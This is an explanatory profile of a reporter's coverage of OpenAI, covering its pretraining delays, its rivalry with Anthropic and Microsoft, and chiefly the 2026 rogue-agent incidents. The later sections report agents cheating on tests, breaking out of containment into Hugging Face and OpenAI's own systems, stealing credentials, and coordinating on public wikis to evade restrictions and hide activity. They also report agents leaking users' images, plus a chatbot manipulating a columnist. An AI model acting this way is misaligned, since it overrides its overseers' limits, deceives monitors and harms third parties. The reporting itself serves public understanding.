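gw (2026), an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as settled fact, and it seems the likeliest one for at least part of the jump. If it is right, Seetharaman described a real failure at one company that others mistook for a limit on the technology.

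The new data is weaker evidence on whether human writing is running out. A model might predict OpenAI's code better because it trained on more code, and the loss figures alone don't show how much of the training material was synthetic. They also leave out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes a similar curve for Anthropic.

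### Microsoft as partner and competitor

Microsoft had reason to care about OpenAI's delays because it was building its AI products on OpenAI's models. Some Microsoft executives were disappointed when OpenAI gave up on Arrakis, according to Fortune (2023).

Tom Dotan and Seetharaman had described the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI in the Journal in June 2023, in "The Awkward Partnership Leading the AI Boom." They argued that the companies depended on each other while competing to sell similar AI services to corporate customers. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology but did not control the company, and some of Microsoft's own researchers complained that they had too little access to the inner workings of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, without more training, but Microsoft went ahead.

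The public already knew that in February 2023 Bing's chatbot had gone on to tell a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The claim about competition also held up. Microsoft added OpenAI to the list of competitors in its 2024 annual report, while remaining OpenAI's largest investor.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

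By 2026 OpenAI's main rival was Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped develop OpenAI's core technology before leaving. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), by Seetharaman and Echo Wang, argues that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the companies' rivalry. Its main evidence is the launch of ChatGPT. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to fast-track a competing product, four people familiar with the matter said. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

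Four sources is a solid number, and Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had published much the same account in The Atlantic in 2023. The reporting shows that the rivalry set ChatGPT's launch date, but not that the AI boom depended on the rivalry. OpenAI already had the model behind ChatGPT and had finished GPT-4, so it would probably have released a chatbot before long anyway.

The same urgency drove both companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Many advisers had expected OpenAI to move first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on June 1, 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later. Reuters reported that executives at both companies pressed their bankers for information about the other, and that some banks set up internal barriers to stop leaks. Anthropic also went public first, in November.

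The feature's best-documented section is about accounting. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in an April memo, which Reuters reviewed, that OpenAI considered Anthropic's financials inflated. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $25, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue. OpenAI subtracts the share that goes to its partner Microsoft before reporting revenue. Anthropic replied that it follows established practice, because it is the "principal" in the sale and the cloud companies are only distribution channels. Either method can be legitimate, depending on who controls the service being sold. Both methods produce the same profit, but anyone comparing the two companies' revenue has to adjust for the difference.

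Dresser had a motive for raising the subject. Two people told Reuters that Anthropic's growth had demoralized OpenAI's staff and that the internal messages were meant to reassure them. The Information reported that Anthropic had more than doubled its annualized sales to $19 billion in the first two months of the year.

The feature's phrase "all-out war" came from Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company, Arena, ranks AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives. Within months they were also accused of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued them and two other companies over the alleged agreement in September. The complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would require an antitrust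 waiver.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures partly to encourage such coordination. He proposed that each lab commit not to pass certain levels of loss until it could monitor its models well enough. Twelve days later, Kaplan released Anthropic's curve in reply. He wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures, though he thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

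## What did she report about OpenAI's rogue agents?

In early July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on an internal cybersecurity test. (An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code terminal.) The agents also compromised four accounts at four other companies. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible. Reuters reported that the company realized this only after Hugging Face contained the attack, contacted the FBI and went public. OpenAI said this version of events contained inaccuracies but didn't respond when Reuters asked what they were.

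Reuters then published several stories about what else OpenAI's agents had done. Seetharaman shares the byline on three of them with Raphael Satter, a colleague in Washington.

### The first hints of more escapes

Reuters' *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens* (2026), published on July 31, cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had found other cases of agents escaping containment, the closed environment meant to hold them during tests. One source said these escapes were limited and the agents apparently never left OpenAI's network.

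Reuters could not establish how many incidents there were, when they happened or under what circumstances. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied them. A spokesperson pointed to a statement from three days earlier, in which the company said it was reviewing "broader activity from our models." The Pakistani broadcaster Aaj ran the story without a reporter's name, so Seetharaman's part in it is unconfirmed.

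OpenAI confirmed the main point on August 26 in a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in, which also described two incidents on July 19 in which agents hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), a Reuters story credited only to Satter, agents in one incident escaped their testing environment and reached other connected systems. In the other, they stole OpenAI credentials and tampered with the company's cloud environment. Reuters could not date the escapes it reported in July, which its source had called limited, so outsiders cannot tell whether those were the July 19 incidents.

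The report also said that agents had cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one involving a spreadsheet. This suggests a more general habit, since some rule-breaking is less surprising on a hacking test, which rewards breaking into things. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior.

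### Fifteen thousand edits on a German wiki

The agent story that is most clearly Seetharaman's came out on September 4, with her name in both the byline and the credit line. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that a swarm of agents had turned a German website into a message board. The site, DseWiki, is a largely dormant wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents there. Among them were Cormac Slade Byrd, who worked in quantitative trading before moving into AI research, and Sydney Von Arx, who runs Nightingale, a nonprofit focused on AI safety. The group had searched for unauthorized agents online after the Hugging Face attack, and gave Reuters its report before publishing it.

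The agents seem to have been answering research questions under a time limit, and they left answers for one another. They also traded ways to cheat, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) dates their first posts on DseWiki to May 24. A human moderator cleaned up on June 2, but from June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed somebody deleting pages, they made backup copies. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst in early July.

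About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher," and server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact proves much alone, since an agent can use any name and Microsoft has many customers. The researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI then acknowledged the "wiki incident" in a statement on X, which removed most of the doubt.

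It is much less clear when OpenAI learned of the activity. Two people told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The statement on X did not say what the company had known or when. The employees' visits might help show when OpenAI learned of it, but accounts of their timing differ. Seetharaman and Satter placed the visits after the episode, whereas Nolan wrote that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI arrived. If Nolan has the order right, somebody at OpenAI probably knew by early July, though perhaps only the staff running the tests.

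An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "unable to meaningfully respond" to a report it had not reviewed, and that Reuters and the researchers had both declined to share it. OpenAI might have spotted mistakes in the research, so the complaint is fair on those details. But OpenAI could have checked its own records for when it found out, so not having seen the report is a poor reason for not saying.

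OpenAI responded to some points. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik considered the agents' tampering with the site a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed this after analyzing the material the day before publication. It also said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

### Ten more sites, or 23

On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the same swarm appeared to have left messages on more than ten other websites. Both are in the byline, but the credit line names only Satter, so the story is weak evidence of what Seetharaman herself found.

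Reuters reviewed the work of six investigators or groups, three of whom had posted their findings on social media. Those it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten sites but disagreed on the total. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found traces on at least ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters said it could not verify each claim.

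Many of the investigators searched for text, usernames or odd questions that had also appeared on the German wiki, such as queries about cancer in Iowa. Much of the work therefore started from the same pages, so the six sets of findings don't independently confirm one another. The totals also depend on how close a match each investigator required. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a volunteer group that found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites. Most of its finds were a handful of posts, and nobody had yet traced the activity on most of the new sites to any company. Reuters' headline attributed all the activity to OpenAI's agents, but for some of the sites this evidence was too weak to support that.

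Reuters was more careful about the harm, saying the behavior fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. A chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher received close to 30 edits over about two months, according to Fortune (2026). But Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said its operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents and that OpenAI had not been in touch.

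OpenAI did not directly address the number of sites or say why it had kept the activity quiet for months. It told Reuters that it was reviewing agent activity more broadly and had not yet found anything else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in.

### Leaked images and an uncertain total

*Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), published on September 25, made that assurance less comforting. In it, Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, described a break-in at a government health data portal in June. He said OpenAI had discovered it in August and reported it on September 10, in an email to a general government inbox. If so, OpenAI already knew about the break-in when it gave Reuters its statement the day before the article appeared. The statement could still have been accurate, since the Australian case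 may have been less severe, but it gave no hint that agents had broken into a government system.

The new disclosure in the September 25 story was that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI announced the leak itself, so this account does not rely on unnamed sources. The company declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people, or when the agents had posted them. It said that most of the images were offline and that it was asking hosting providers to remove the rest.

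The agents had the images because OpenAI uses some consumers' data in training unless they opt out. OpenAI first strips out names, contact information and metadata, and says this should make it difficult to trace the material to anyone. But removing these details does little to hide the identity of a user whose face is in an image. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the process might also miss some personal information, which could then leak while a model was working.

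Nobody could give Reuters a firm total of incidents. One person briefed on the matter estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen by mid-September, and two people said the number was still rising as staff searched the agents' logs. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents that the company, outside researchers or Albanese had made public. The totals are hard to compare because the estimate covered anything "undesirable" and it is unclear how much the lists overlap. OpenAI said its review would take months and that it had notified dozens of third parties about improper activity.

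### Did OpenAI's lawyers hold back the inquiry?

Anyone can read the wiki edits, and Willison turned the researchers' data into a database that outsiders can search. Readers can't check what people inside OpenAI knew or said to one another in the same way.

| Claim | Main evidence | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents made more than 15,000 edits on the German wiki | Public pages and published data | Acknowledged the incident |
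| Agents used more than ten other sites | Public traces, with weaker links to OpenAI for some sites | Did not address the number |
| Officials knew about the wiki for weeks | Two unnamed people | Did not say when it found out |
| Efforts to widen the inquiry met resistance | Four unnamed people | Called the claim about its legal team false |

Seetharaman and Satter reported the last and most serious claim on September 4. They wrote that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity. Four people familiar with the matter said that attempts to do so "met resistance from others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers." OpenAI replied: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

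The denial is quite narrow, as Willison said, because it covers only one department and one incident. It would still be true if someone outside the legal team had opposed a wider inquiry, or if a lawyer had opposed looking into other incidents.

Three weeks later, Reuters summarized its earlier story as saying that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged investigators from expanding the inquiry to other incidents. That is somewhat stronger than the original story, which listed legal advisers among those who resisted. Reuters paraphrased OpenAI as saying that its lawyers "did not discourage deeper investigation," which contradicts the sources more directly than the company's first reply did.

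Nolan's account in Fortune went further than either version, saying that unnamed OpenAI employees had acknowledged knowing about the wiki and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters reported that officials kept the incident quiet and, separately, that some people resisted a wider inquiry. It did not describe its sources as employees or report that executives had pressured anyone into silence.

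Willison doubted that a cover-up made sense when the evidence was on public websites. But the evidence had been there since May, and outsiders found it only in late August, after a deliberate search, so OpenAI could have hoped that nobody would look. A more innocent explanation is that a lawyer might have advised the team to finish with Hugging Face before starting on anything else, which an investigator could easily have seen as obstruction.

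The September 25 story added some support. Two people familiar with the investigation described it as locked down, shaped by company lawyers and unusually compartmentalized. Three people said roughly 100 people had taken part in some way in the effort to understand the Hugging Face hack. So even a well-placed source may have seen only part of the inquiry.

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, the evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, for an outside review, but it set the terms. Nolan reported that the review covered roughly the week of the breach, left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and gave the researchers only a few days on site. This confirms that OpenAI kept at least one inquiry narrow, but not that its lawyers were the reason. There probably was a disagreement about scope, given the four sources and a denial that at first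 left so much open, but the only evidence about the lawyers' role is the two sides' conflicting accounts.

### New rules and questions from officials

After the wiki story, OpenAI argued that the AI industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. On September 16 it published its own voluntary framework, which covers misalignment, the industry's word for AI that fails to follow human intentions. OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain." Nine days later it disclosed the leaked images but would not say whether they showed real people.

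The European Union has binding rules. Its AI Act, Nolan explains, gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. If the wiki hijacking counts as serious and OpenAI had known about it for weeks, the report may have been late.

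No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Two Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York, had written to the company after the Hugging Face attack. Ryan said they had asked whether it knew of similar cases and that OpenAI had refused to answer. OpenAI's reply was dated August 31, four days before the wiki story. In a letter of September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. If Reuters' two sources are right, OpenAI officials already knew about the wiki when the company replied.

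### Older warnings about security

Staff had complained about rushed safety testing in 2024, and employees made similar complaints before the agents escaped. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (September 29, 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the agents went rogue, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The Times' reporters saw the messages.

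Reuters published its own story about staff warnings on November 3. It is unclear whether Seetharaman worked on it, because the copy in the Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper, credits Reuters without naming a reporter. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, some of them before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

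These warnings were mainly about people stealing OpenAI's secrets, whereas the two employees in the Times' story worried about how closely the company watched its models. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have put off intruders, but AI agents can now search through that much material. Three sources also told Reuters that changes to the internal tools for testing models had not always gone through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026).

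OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organizations. OpenAI added that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared repository does not contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. OpenAI was describing its current practice, and it did not dispute most of the complaints about earlier years.

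Reuters opened the story with a recording device that OpenAI had found in an executive conference room. Federal prosecutors charged a Saudi national, who was an OpenAI engineer at the time, with planting it. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The search fits the complaint that too many employees had access to too much information, but nobody has shown that lax security made the bugging possible.

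OpenAI had begun to change course by then. One source told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. The day before the story ran, OpenAI said publicly that 25 percent of its product engineers had taken part in a drive to find and fix weaknesses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).
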